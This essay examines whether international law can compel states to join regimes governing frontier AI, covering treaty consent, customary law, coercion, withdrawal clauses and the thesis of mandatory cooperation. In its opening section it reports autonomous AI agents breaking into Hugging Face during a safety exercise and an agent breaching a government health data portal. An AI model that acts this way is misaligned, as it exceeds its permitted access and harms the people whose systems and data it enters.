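# Whether states can be compelled to join international regimes governing frontier AI

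## What it would mean to compel a state, and which AI regimes are at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them. Proposals to govern it internationally usually call for a regime. A regime is a set of rules and institutions, usually based on a treaty, through which states jointly manage a subject, as they already do with civil aviation and nuclear safeguards. International law starts from the premise that each state chooses which treaties to accept, so a state that hosts leading AI developers can, in principle, stay outside any AI treaty. The question is what other states could lawfully do in response.

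The question matters more because frontier AI is concentrated in a few countries. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, while the risks affect every country. They count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian statute. They estimate that France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere) both fall short. Chip production is concentrated too. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors used to train models, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production lines.

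Suppose a hundred states agree to limit the size of training runs and one state with large developers declines. The members forgo larger training runs, the most capable systems appear anyway, and some companies may move to where the limit does not apply. The state that declined is a holdout, meaning a state outside a treaty regime that needs it and is weaker without it. Two or three states would certainly be holdouts if they stayed outside an AI treaty, but most would not.

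AI has also already harmed other countries. The US government broadcaster Voice of America reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As Schwab and colleagues put it, governments without a frontier developer face models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Their options depend heavily on what the company's home government is willing to do.

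### Four senses of "compelled"

People who argue over whether a state could be forced into an AI regime often mean different things, and the right answer can depend on which they mean.

A state might be bound by a rule it did not accept. In the extreme case, it would have a legal duty to join a particular regime. More commonly, the law might hold a state outside the regime to the same conduct that the treaty requires of members, without making it a member. This difference has practical consequences for frontier AI. A non-member bound by a limit on training would not have to report to the regime's secretariat or admit its inspectors, and without reports or inspections, outsiders would have trouble checking whether it complied with a limit on computation.

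A state might instead owe only a duty to cooperate, which means notifying other states, consulting them and negotiating in good faith on a shared matter. Countries along the same river have roughly this kind of obligation when one of them plans a dam. A state under this duty can't ignore the others or merely pretend to negotiate, but it can end honest talks without an agreement.

Members of a regime can also press a holdout to join by refusing to trade with it, denying it chips or shutting its companies out of their markets. The holdout remains legally free to stay out and bear the consequences. Governments already use such measures in AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The United States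 is using these controls to protect its technological lead. No regime exists yet for China to join, but if one did, the same controls could be used to press it to do so.

The last means of compulsion is force, such as a blockade, sabotage or a strike on a data centre. Force can stop a project, but it is much worse at making a state join a regime, because membership requires a government to keep doing things such as reporting and opening its facilities to inspection.

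A state may neglect a duty to cooperate without facing any consequences, or face serious consequences for a refusal that breaks no rule.

### The legal vocabulary

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that they intend to be legally binding. A state that signs a treaty signals support and usually an intention to ratify it. The main obligations come with ratification, the state's formal acceptance of the treaty after any approval its constitution requires. (The US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify what US law calls a treaty, but presidents also conclude other international agreements without that vote.) A state that has accepted a treaty in force is a party to it, and every other state is a non-party. Most multilateral treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force, so the terms of a treaty with dozens of signatures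 may still not bind any state.

A practice can become customary law without a written agreement if states generally follow it because they regard it as legally required. The rule then applies to states in general, including those that never signed a treaty on the subject. Diplomatic immunity, for example, was customary law long before a 1961 treaty codified it.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and people, free of outside command. It implies sovereign equality, the first principle listed in the Charter of the United Nations, under which all states have equal legal standing and none may dictate terms to another. This protects weak states from strong ones, and it also prevents a hundred small countries from binding the United States or China to a treaty by vote.

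### What exists, and whom it binds

The only treaty devoted to AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention would have little effect on a company training a frontier model. Parties must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, but for other companies each party may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development before release, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

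The convention has not attracted broad global participation either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it did not have them a year after opening for signature. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states from outside the organisation that took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income countries. None came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, which means that China did not take part.

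The United Nations has two newer bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI in reports that prescribe no policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The panel lost some of its standing through the American vote but no legal power, because neither body can give orders to states.

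The declarations from the international AI summits are weaker still, because they are political texts that don't legally bind the governments that sign them. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

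The remaining arrangement is between the two states that matter most, the United States and China. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN. Around a summit in Washington the same week, the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and on further talks. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). UDN gave 27 November as the date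 of the second session, and a Caixin column published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as upcoming, so the dialogue had met once by then.

Both governments present this as an arrangement to talk and to warn each other, and much of it is still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, lists similar details to settle: which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. It argues that the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. If the two governments took that advice,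 they would move closer to a real obligation, though one owed only to each other.

An understanding on military AI is looser still. According to Bessent, President Trump and President Xi agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the governments did not put this in a written statement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

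Some binding domestic law on frontier AI exists, but not much. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer models in Europe, but it places no obligations on the United States government.

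### Where the United States and China stand

The American position has been consistent since 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In November 2026, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

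His administration is nonetheless willing to talk. Bessent said that month that he expected the dialogue with China to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In these statements, the administration rejects rules set by an international body but accepts bilateral exchanges that bind neither side.

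The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues, as Schwab and colleagues summarise him, that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. This goes too far as a legal claim, since a treaty the United States had ratified would bind it like any other party. It seems right as a forecast of what the present administration would ratify, but if a regime took several years to negotiate, a different president would probably be in office by then. Opinion in Washington is also divided. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

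China sounds more welcoming. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Global Times reports that at the November meeting Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

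None of these statements offers to cap Chinese development or admit foreign inspectors, and China's preference for the UN as the venue is little evidence of what limits it would accept there. The statements therefore don't show that China is ready for a binding regime and only the United States is holding out. Both governments seem content with something modest for now. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

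### The regimes on offer

How much this matters depends on the kind of regime. Here are the main proposals, roughly in order of how much damage a holdout could do:

- A scientific assessment body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would gather evidence and leave decisions to governments.
- An incident-reporting regime would require states to warn one another when an AI system causes serious harm across borders or nearly does.
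- A joint laboratory, often likened to the physics centre CERN, would pool some or all frontier development under international control.
- A certification regime would set safety standards, audit whether each state enforces them on its own developers, and restrict trade with states that fail.
- A "red lines" treaty would prohibit particular uses or capabilities, such as AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons.
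- A regime of limits would cap or halt training above a set amount of computation and verify this by inspecting chips and data centres, as in a draft agreement on superintelligence that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

The UN's scientific panel can do most of its work even if the United States objects. A cap on training could not last long if either the United States or China objected, because a single state with enough chips and a capable developer could build what all the others had agreed not to.

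## The rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how states make, interpret and leave treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party (a "third State") without that state's consent. If a hundred states agreed by treaty that no country may train a model above 10^26 operations, the United States or China could reject the treaty and go on training above that limit.

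The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, and the United Nations counts 119 parties to it. China joined in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. This makes little difference, because the rule on non-parties is older than the convention and the US government treats much of the text as customary law.

A non-party can also accept a single obligation without joining the treaty. Under Article 35, the treaty's parties must intend to create the obligation, and the non-party must accept it expressly and in writing. The United States could, for example, accept a duty to report serious AI incidents to a regime's secretariat while staying outside its cap on training. Under Article 37, it could not then drop the duty without the parties' consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. Treaties often let members withdraw, so a single obligation might be harder to leave than full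 membership.

Under Article 40 of the convention, an amendment does not bind even a treaty member if that member has not accepted it. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), written by the UN legal experts who drafted the convention, treats this as a plain application of the rule on non-parties. The rule in Article 40 would make a compute cap hard to maintain, because members would have to keep lowering the cap as better algorithms got more out of each operation, and any member could refuse the new figure. Drafters can avoid this by writing a different procedure into the original treaty. The commission cites a 1949 road traffic convention under which an amendment passed by two-thirds of a conference takes effect for every party except those that declare they reject it. Under a rail convention it also cites, an amendment binds all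 parties unless a third of them object. A state that joined an AI treaty with the rail procedure would accept in advance that later limits could bind it over its objection, but the procedure would still bind only members.

### The *Lotus* judgment

Voluntarism is the view that only rules a state has consented to can bind it. Its supporters usually begin with the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and the two governments asked the court whether it had the right to do so. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule allowing the prosecution, but the court held that France had to identify a rule forbidding it, which France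 could not do. The judges wrote that the rules of law binding on states "emanate from their own free will" and that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed.

On this reasoning, a government needs no permission for a large training run, and anyone who objects must identify a rule that prohibits it. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, thinks international law gives consent far too much weight, but he accepts that the default rule matters. In his example, no rule forbids an upstream state to pollute a river, so its downstream neighbours have to bribe, shame or pressure it into stopping, and the upstream state bargains from the stronger position. A state that refused to join an AI regime would have the same advantage.

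However, the *Lotus* passage supports less than voluntarists claim. The judges said that states express their will in treaties or in "usages generally accepted", and a usage can be generally accepted without every state having agreed to it. They were also deciding who may prosecute a sailor, which is a very different question from whether a state may stay outside a regime that others think necessary.

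A holdout would do better to cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Guzman quotes only the first half of a sentence from it, that international law has no rules except those the states concerned have accepted. The full sentence is about armaments: no rule limits the level of a state's arms unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise. A government that regards frontier AI as a military capability could apply this directly to a compute cap. Its opponents would reasonably reply that a model used mainly to write software is not a weapon, but the same data centre can serve both civilian and military purposes.

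Governments have also explicitly claimed the freedom to stay out of treaties. In the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), a political declaration by the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states, the signatories recognised each other's right "to be or not to be a party to bilateral or multilateral treaties".

### Could a compute cap become custom?

Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states that have not accepted the treaty if the rule becomes customary law, which can happen when states generally follow it as a legal duty. The International Law Commission's 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* restate the method for identifying such rules and make an exception for persistent objectors. The commission's members disagreed about whether the method rests on consent. According to United Nations records of their debate, Mr. Park took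 the conclusions to be voluntarist, while a colleague called the approach pragmatic.

In 1969 the International Court of Justice set demanding conditions for binding a state to a rule from a treaty it has not joined. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to a method for dividing the seabed set out in a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but not ratified. The court ruled for West Germany. It looked for widespread and nearly uniform practice that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It gave little weight to what the convention's own members did, because a state that follows a treaty it has joined may be doing so only because the treaty requires it.

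A compute cap would almost certainly fail this test as long as the United States or China stayed out. Compliance by a hundred member states would count for little, since they would be following their own treaty and most could not exceed the cap anyway. France faced a similar problem in the *Lotus* case, where it showed that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions on the high seas. The judges answered that abstaining creates custom only if states abstain because they feel a legal duty to. If no company in a country can train a frontier model, the lack of training there is not evidence that its government feels such a duty.

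The two states that train such models are also the ones a cap would specially affect. The members' lawyers could answer that an uncontrolled system would endanger every country, so every country is specially affected. This stretches the meaning of "specially" considerably, though no court has ruled on such a claim. Even if the claim succeeded, a cap expressed as a number of operations is poorly suited to customary law, which changes slowly and has no procedure for updating a figure.

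Even if a cap on training became customary law, a state would be exempt if it had objected clearly while the rule was still forming, made its objection known to other states and maintained it ever since. The American speech to the Security Council in September 2025 would be a start, but it rejected centralised international control of AI and did not address a limit on training. To be sure of the exemption, the United States would have to object repeatedly to the limit itself, which would take little effort.

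Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 95 signatories to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. In 2018 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them and that they did not accept that it contributed to customary law.

Custom is more likely to form where the leading states agree with everyone else. The nearest candidate in AI is human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024. According to Bessent, the later understanding between Trump and Xi extends to military decisions in general. Neither commitment shows that the two governments consider themselves legally bound, but other states could build on the principle if both countries kept repeating it in writing and acted on it.

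### Rules that bind regardless of consent

A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it. Article 53 defines such a norm as one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts as allowing no exceptions. The bans on genocide, slavery and aggression are the usual examples. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, so two governments could not lawfully agree to build an AI system for carrying out a genocide. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm also ends existing treaties that conflict with it.

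The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough to satisfy "as a whole", even if some states object. In theory, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch could therefore gain this status over a few objections. But a majority without the United States and China would probably not be representative on AI. The accepted examples are also mostly prohibitions. They don't oblige anyone to file reports with a secretariat or open a data centre to inspectors, which a compute cap would need.

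Some lawyers recognise a further exception for treaties that create a status valid for everyone, which they call objective regimes. In 1856 Russia agreed with Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Sweden was not a party, but in 1920 a commission of jurists working for the League of Nations held that Sweden could rely on the agreement. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN's founders, as the vast majority of the world's states, had created an organisation whose legal personality even non-members had to recognise. The International Law Commission considered an article on objective regimes in the 1960s but decided against it because it was too controversial.

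An AI agency founded by a hundred states might benefit from the 1949 opinion. For example, it could bring a claim in its own name if a non-member injured one of its staff. But the opinion would give it no authority over the non-member's computers. The Åland agreement restricted the islands because Russia, which ruled them, had accepted the restriction. Similarly, the United States would have to accept a treaty's restrictions before they could bind a data centre in Texas.

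Article 75 preserves any treaty obligations that an aggressor state may acquire, even without consenting, through measures that other states take against its aggression in line with the UN Charter. The drafters had the settlements after the Second World War in mind. After an invasion carried out with AI weapons, such a settlement might restrict the aggressor's military data centres. Refusing to sign a treaty is not aggression, and neither is training a large model, so the article cannot be used to bind a state that merely declines to join.

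### Signatures obtained by pressure

The members might instead try to force a holdout to sign. Under Article 51, a signature has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the negotiator personally. *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a scholarly commentary, explains that until the end of the Second World War this was the only kind of coercion that invalidated a treaty, so a state that signed because it had been threatened or defeated in war was still bound. Threats against a negotiator counted because a state can consent only through a representative, and a representative who fears for his life is not expressing the state's will. The nineteenth-century jurist Bluntschli gave the example of a Polish assembly that voted for ratification while troops surrounded the hall.

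Article 52 reversed this by making a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. *ILC's 1966 Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1967), a journal comment on the draft, describes the same principle in national law, where invalidity is the sanction for unlawful force because nobody should gain a right from a wrong. The article does not cover lawful force, so a peace treaty that ends a war of self-defence can be valid.

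Unlawful force cannot create a valid duty to join a treaty. If several governments threatened to bomb a country's data centres unless it joined a compute cap, its consent would have no legal effect, although the treaty would continue among the other members. The country could also raise the objection years later. With most defects, such as fraud or error, a state that learns of the problem and goes along with the treaty anyway loses its right to object, but Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not extend this rule to coercion.

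The law treats economic pressure differently from armed force. At the Vienna conference, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states proposed that "force" in Article 52 should include economic and political pressure. Many former colonies suspected that richer states had used such pressure to obtain military bases and concessions from them. Western governments replied that the Charter's ban on force meant armed force, and that nobody could draw the line between hard bargaining and coercion. If economic pressure made treaties void, a poor country could challenge almost any agreement with a rich one. The sponsors did not press their amendment to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration instead.

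The declaration annexed to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1969) condemns military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, but does not void the resulting treaty. It condemns only pressure that violates sovereign equality and freedom of consent, so a government can argue that its sanctions violated neither.

A country that ratified an AI treaty because the members had cut off its supply of chips would thus be a full party, but it might comply poorly. Guzman points to the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which developing countries accepted as a condition of membership, though most would have preferred to do without it. Compliance has been a major issue since. Violations of an AI treaty could also be harder to detect, since a concealed training run could be much harder to spot than the sale of pirated films in a market.

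### Leaving a treaty

A state that has joined may still be able to leave. Article 54 lets it leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission regarded the grounds in its draft, together with any in the treaty itself, as a complete list, so a state may not invent its own. Under Article 43, a state that leaves still has any duties that bind it independently of the treaty, for example under customary law.

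Article 62 contains one more ground, a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke suggests that, under a treaty limiting frontier AI, a change could meet this test if it gave a non-signatory a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating such a limit would foresee this danger.

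Governments negotiating on security rarely rely on these default rules. They usually write in a "supreme interests" clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. The party has to give notice and usually its reasons, but it makes the judgment itself and needs nobody's approval. Environmental treaties tend to ask for notice alone. Exit terms vary a good deal:

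| Treaty | Notice | Reason needed | Who has left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None | Japan, which ended the treaty for all parties |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
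| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after an initial three | None | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. It could leave an AI treaty just as easily, citing a Chinese breakthrough or a suspicion that China was cheating.

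North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still disputed. It joined in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. Many parties have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in breach. The treaty's members have not taken a joint decision on North Korea's status. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it return to the treaty, which it has not done.

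Finke, who presented the paper on exit at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, tries to design terms for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. In the scenario, the NATO countries and China are members. A few states outside the agreement have much less capability, though enough to matter. No member can switch off another's chips, and members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

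Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Members would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke's model is the ozone regime, in which governments committed to research in 1985 and agreed binding limits two years later. Finke would instead put limits in force from the start, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

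Any member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. One reason is that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and a state with no lawful exit may cheat. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside state that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outside state was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such state existed.

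A single capable holdout would thus weaken the regime in two ways: it would stay outside the cap, and it would give every member a reason to ask for an easy way out. The four-month notice period also seems to favour a member that plans ahead. A limit on training runs does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips or building data centres, so a member could have everything in place before it gave notice, while the others would have four months to prepare.

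The five-year term may be the larger weakness. A government that wanted the cap gone could refuse to approve the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the term to end, without needing an extraordinary event or a notice period. Finke suggests a variation in which a chosen group of signatories approves the next phase for everyone, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to that group.

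## The argument that international law makes cooperation mandatory

*Mandatory Multilateralism* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2019), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that international law often requires states to handle a shared matter jointly, even if no treaty obliges them to, and that refusing to negotiate about it can itself be unlawful. By contrast, under the rules described so far, a government can refuse a treaty and ignore every invitation to discuss it without breaking the law, unless custom or a peremptory norm covers the subject.

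Evan Criddle teaches law at William & Mary and Evan Fox-Decent at McGill. In 2026 they published a book-length version of the argument, in which they renamed the thesis "mandatory cooperation". The new name fits better because many of the leading cases involve only two neighbouring states and a river.

### From equality to a duty to negotiate

The argument starts from an old maxim that nobody may judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company may not hear its lawsuit, even if she tries to be fair. States usually have no judge with automatic authority over them, so governments have tended to decide for themselves what their rights are. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, counted this power among the privileges of a sovereign.

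This usually causes no trouble, because international law gives each state a sphere of its own. France can set its own taxes without deciding anything for Spain. But if a river flows from France into Spain and France alone decides how much water to take, it also decides how much Spain has left. It has then ruled on Spain's rights in a dispute to which it is a party. Since the two states are legal equals, neither may do this to the other. They have to agree or ask a third party to decide.

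The argument's best illustration is a dispute over the Rio Grande. In October 1894 Mexico's envoy in Washington, Matías Romero, complained that American farmers were drawing so much water that communities around Ciudad Juárez might not survive. In a legal opinion on the complaint, the US attorney general, Judson Harmon, held that every nation has absolute sovereignty within its own territory and that only its own consent can limit this. The United States had never agreed to leave water for Mexican farms, so he concluded that it could take as much as it liked.

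Harmon's reasoning works just as well for Mexico, which was also sovereign within its territory and had never agreed to lose its river. If sovereignty is absolute, each country can forbid what the other claims a right to do. This is a serious problem for voluntarists, who follow the *Lotus* judgment in treating acting alone as the neutral starting point. A shared river has no neutral starting point, because one state will lose something it regards as its own without having consented.

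A voluntarist can answer that Mexico had no right to the water until some rule gave it one. On this view, the dry fields were a misfortune for Mexico but not a limit on its sovereignty. Guzman's example of the upstream polluter relies on the same reasoning. The answer was respectable in Harmon's day, but it is now hard to maintain for rivers, because a century of treaties and judgments has given downstream states rights. It remains respectable for subjects where nobody has settled who has a right to what, since equality forbids one state to override another's rights but doesn't determine what those rights are.

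The American government did not act on Harmon's opinion. A joint boundary commission studied the river, and in a 1906 treaty the United States promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet of water a year (about 74 million cubic metres). The two authors see this as respect for Mexico's sovereign rights. However, the treaty states that delivering the water does not recognise any Mexican claim to it, and that the United States concedes no general principle. The treaty is weak evidence of customary law because the United States denied in it that it was acting out of legal duty.

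### Where the duty applies

The 2019 article bases the duty on two ideas, sovereign equality and joint stewardship. The second means that states look after some things together on behalf of everyone, such as fish on the high seas. The 2026 book makes equality the foundation and reduces the question of scope to a single test, which is whether any state has exclusive authority over the matter. The authors find four kinds of case in which none does:

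| Category | Why no state may decide alone | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsettled jurisdiction | Several states claim the same authority and nobody has resolved the claims | Seabed between neighbours that have not agreed a boundary |
| Concurrent jurisdiction | Several states each have authority over the same conduct | A price-fixing cartel with members in several countries |
| Jointly shared jurisdiction | States hold the authority in common | Fish on the high seas |
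| Rights conflict | One state cannot fully use its right without cutting into another's | A dam upstream of a border |

The International Court of Justice's 1969 seabed judgment supports the first category. The court held that West Germany was not bound by a convention it had not ratified, but it ordered West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to negotiate their seabed boundaries. The thesis predicts this combination. The judges said that talks would not be meaningful if a government "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The three countries signed boundary agreements in 1971.

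Support for the other categories is uneven. The authors say that the law has been slow to recognise a duty to cooperate over international cartels or the protection of refugees, although they think equality arguably requires one. They describe their method as a "rational reconstruction", in which they look for the principle that best explains what states and courts do, then use it to criticise the gaps. This is a reasonable way to argue for better law but weaker proof of existing law, because courts usually establish custom one subject at a time. The International Law Commission's 2018 commentary on custom allows some deduction from broader rules, but only with caution and as an aid to examining the evidence.

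The test could also cover far too much. Under it, a state must cooperate whenever it cannot use its powers without affecting matters within another state's competence. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, currencies fall and debts grow in dozens of countries whose governments are responsible for both. Hardly anyone believes that the law obliges the Federal Reserve to negotiate first. To exclude such cases, the test would have to require a conflict with another state's rights or authority, not merely with its interests. Most disputes would then depend on what rights the other state has. There is a long record of decisions on that point for rivers, but not for newer subjects such as frontier AI.

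### What a state has to do

The duty is supposed to have the same content in every field where it applies. A state must follow equitable principles and have due regard for other states' rights. Equity here means fairness in the particular circumstances, which need not mean equal shares. Under the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, the relevant facts include the river's natural features, the needs of each population, the effect of one country's use on the others, and conservation.

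The US Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in 1931, when New Jersey sued to stop New York from taking water out of the Delaware River. Justice Holmes wrote that New York could not use its physical power to cut off the river, and that New Jersey could not demand the river's full flow. The court had to find a division that served both. The argument draws on several such cases between American states, but the analogy is limited because American states have a court above them that can hear a case without the defendant's consent.

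States also have to follow a procedure. A government that wants to build a dam, for example, would first have to investigate its effects downstream and share the findings. It would then consult the affected countries and negotiate with them in good faith. If the talks failed, the governments would have to try mediation, arbitration, a court or some other outside help.

This last stage is the hardest to reconcile with existing law. The UN Charter obliges states to settle their disputes peacefully, but it lets them choose the means. A government may decline arbitration and propose more talks, and the other side may have no court to go to. The authors reply that deadlocked states must keep looking until they find a method that works. In the meantime, each may take provisional steps to protect its position, provided that it tells the others, keeps talking and does nothing irreversible. They say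 this rules out damming rivers or diverting tributaries if the works could permanently harm a neighbour.

The International Court of Justice was less demanding in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on the river that divides them. A 1975 treaty required the two governments to consult about such projects. The judges held that Uruguay had acted unlawfully by authorising the mills before the consultations were over, but that it no longer had to hold off building once the negotiation period had ended without agreement. Argentina obtained a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations, and the one completed mill kept operating. The case concerned a particular treaty, but it suggests that a state which negotiates properly without reaching agreement may then go ahead at its own risk.

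### The Lake Lanoux arbitration

The best-known decision on the duty to negotiate came from an arbitral tribunal in 1957. It concerned Lake Lanoux in the French Pyrenees, whose water runs into the River Carol. The Carol flows through France for about 25 kilometres and then enters Spain. In 1950 France announced that it would divert some of the lake's water to a hydroelectric scheme and return it to the Carol through a tunnel, upstream of the border.

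An 1866 treaty between France and Spain required notice of any works that might change a shared watercourse, to protect both sides' interests. Spain took this to mean that the works needed its consent. France cited another article, which placed water under the sovereignty of the country where it lies, and added that Spain would lose nothing because all the water would be returned.

The tribunal rejected the Spanish reading. If Spain had to consent, it could stop any development on the French side for a bad reason or for no reason, and France would lose control of its own territory. The arbitrators also found no custom or general principle outside the treaty that required a state to reach an agreement with its neighbours before using the power of an international river.

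The arbitrators said that France still had to take Spain's interests into account, satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed, and show that it was genuinely trying to reconcile the two. They gave examples of bad faith that could bring sanctions: breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delay, disregard for agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals. France had done none of these things. It had given notice, negotiated at length, arranged to return the water in a way that suited Spanish farmers, and gone to arbitration, so it was entitled to build.

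Spain also complained that the scheme would leave it dependent on France, which could shut off the water in future. The tribunal dismissed this on the facts, because France could not cut the supply without seriously injuring its own interests. The paper takes this to mean that a real prospect of domination might have changed the result. That is plausible, though the tribunal did not have to decide the point.

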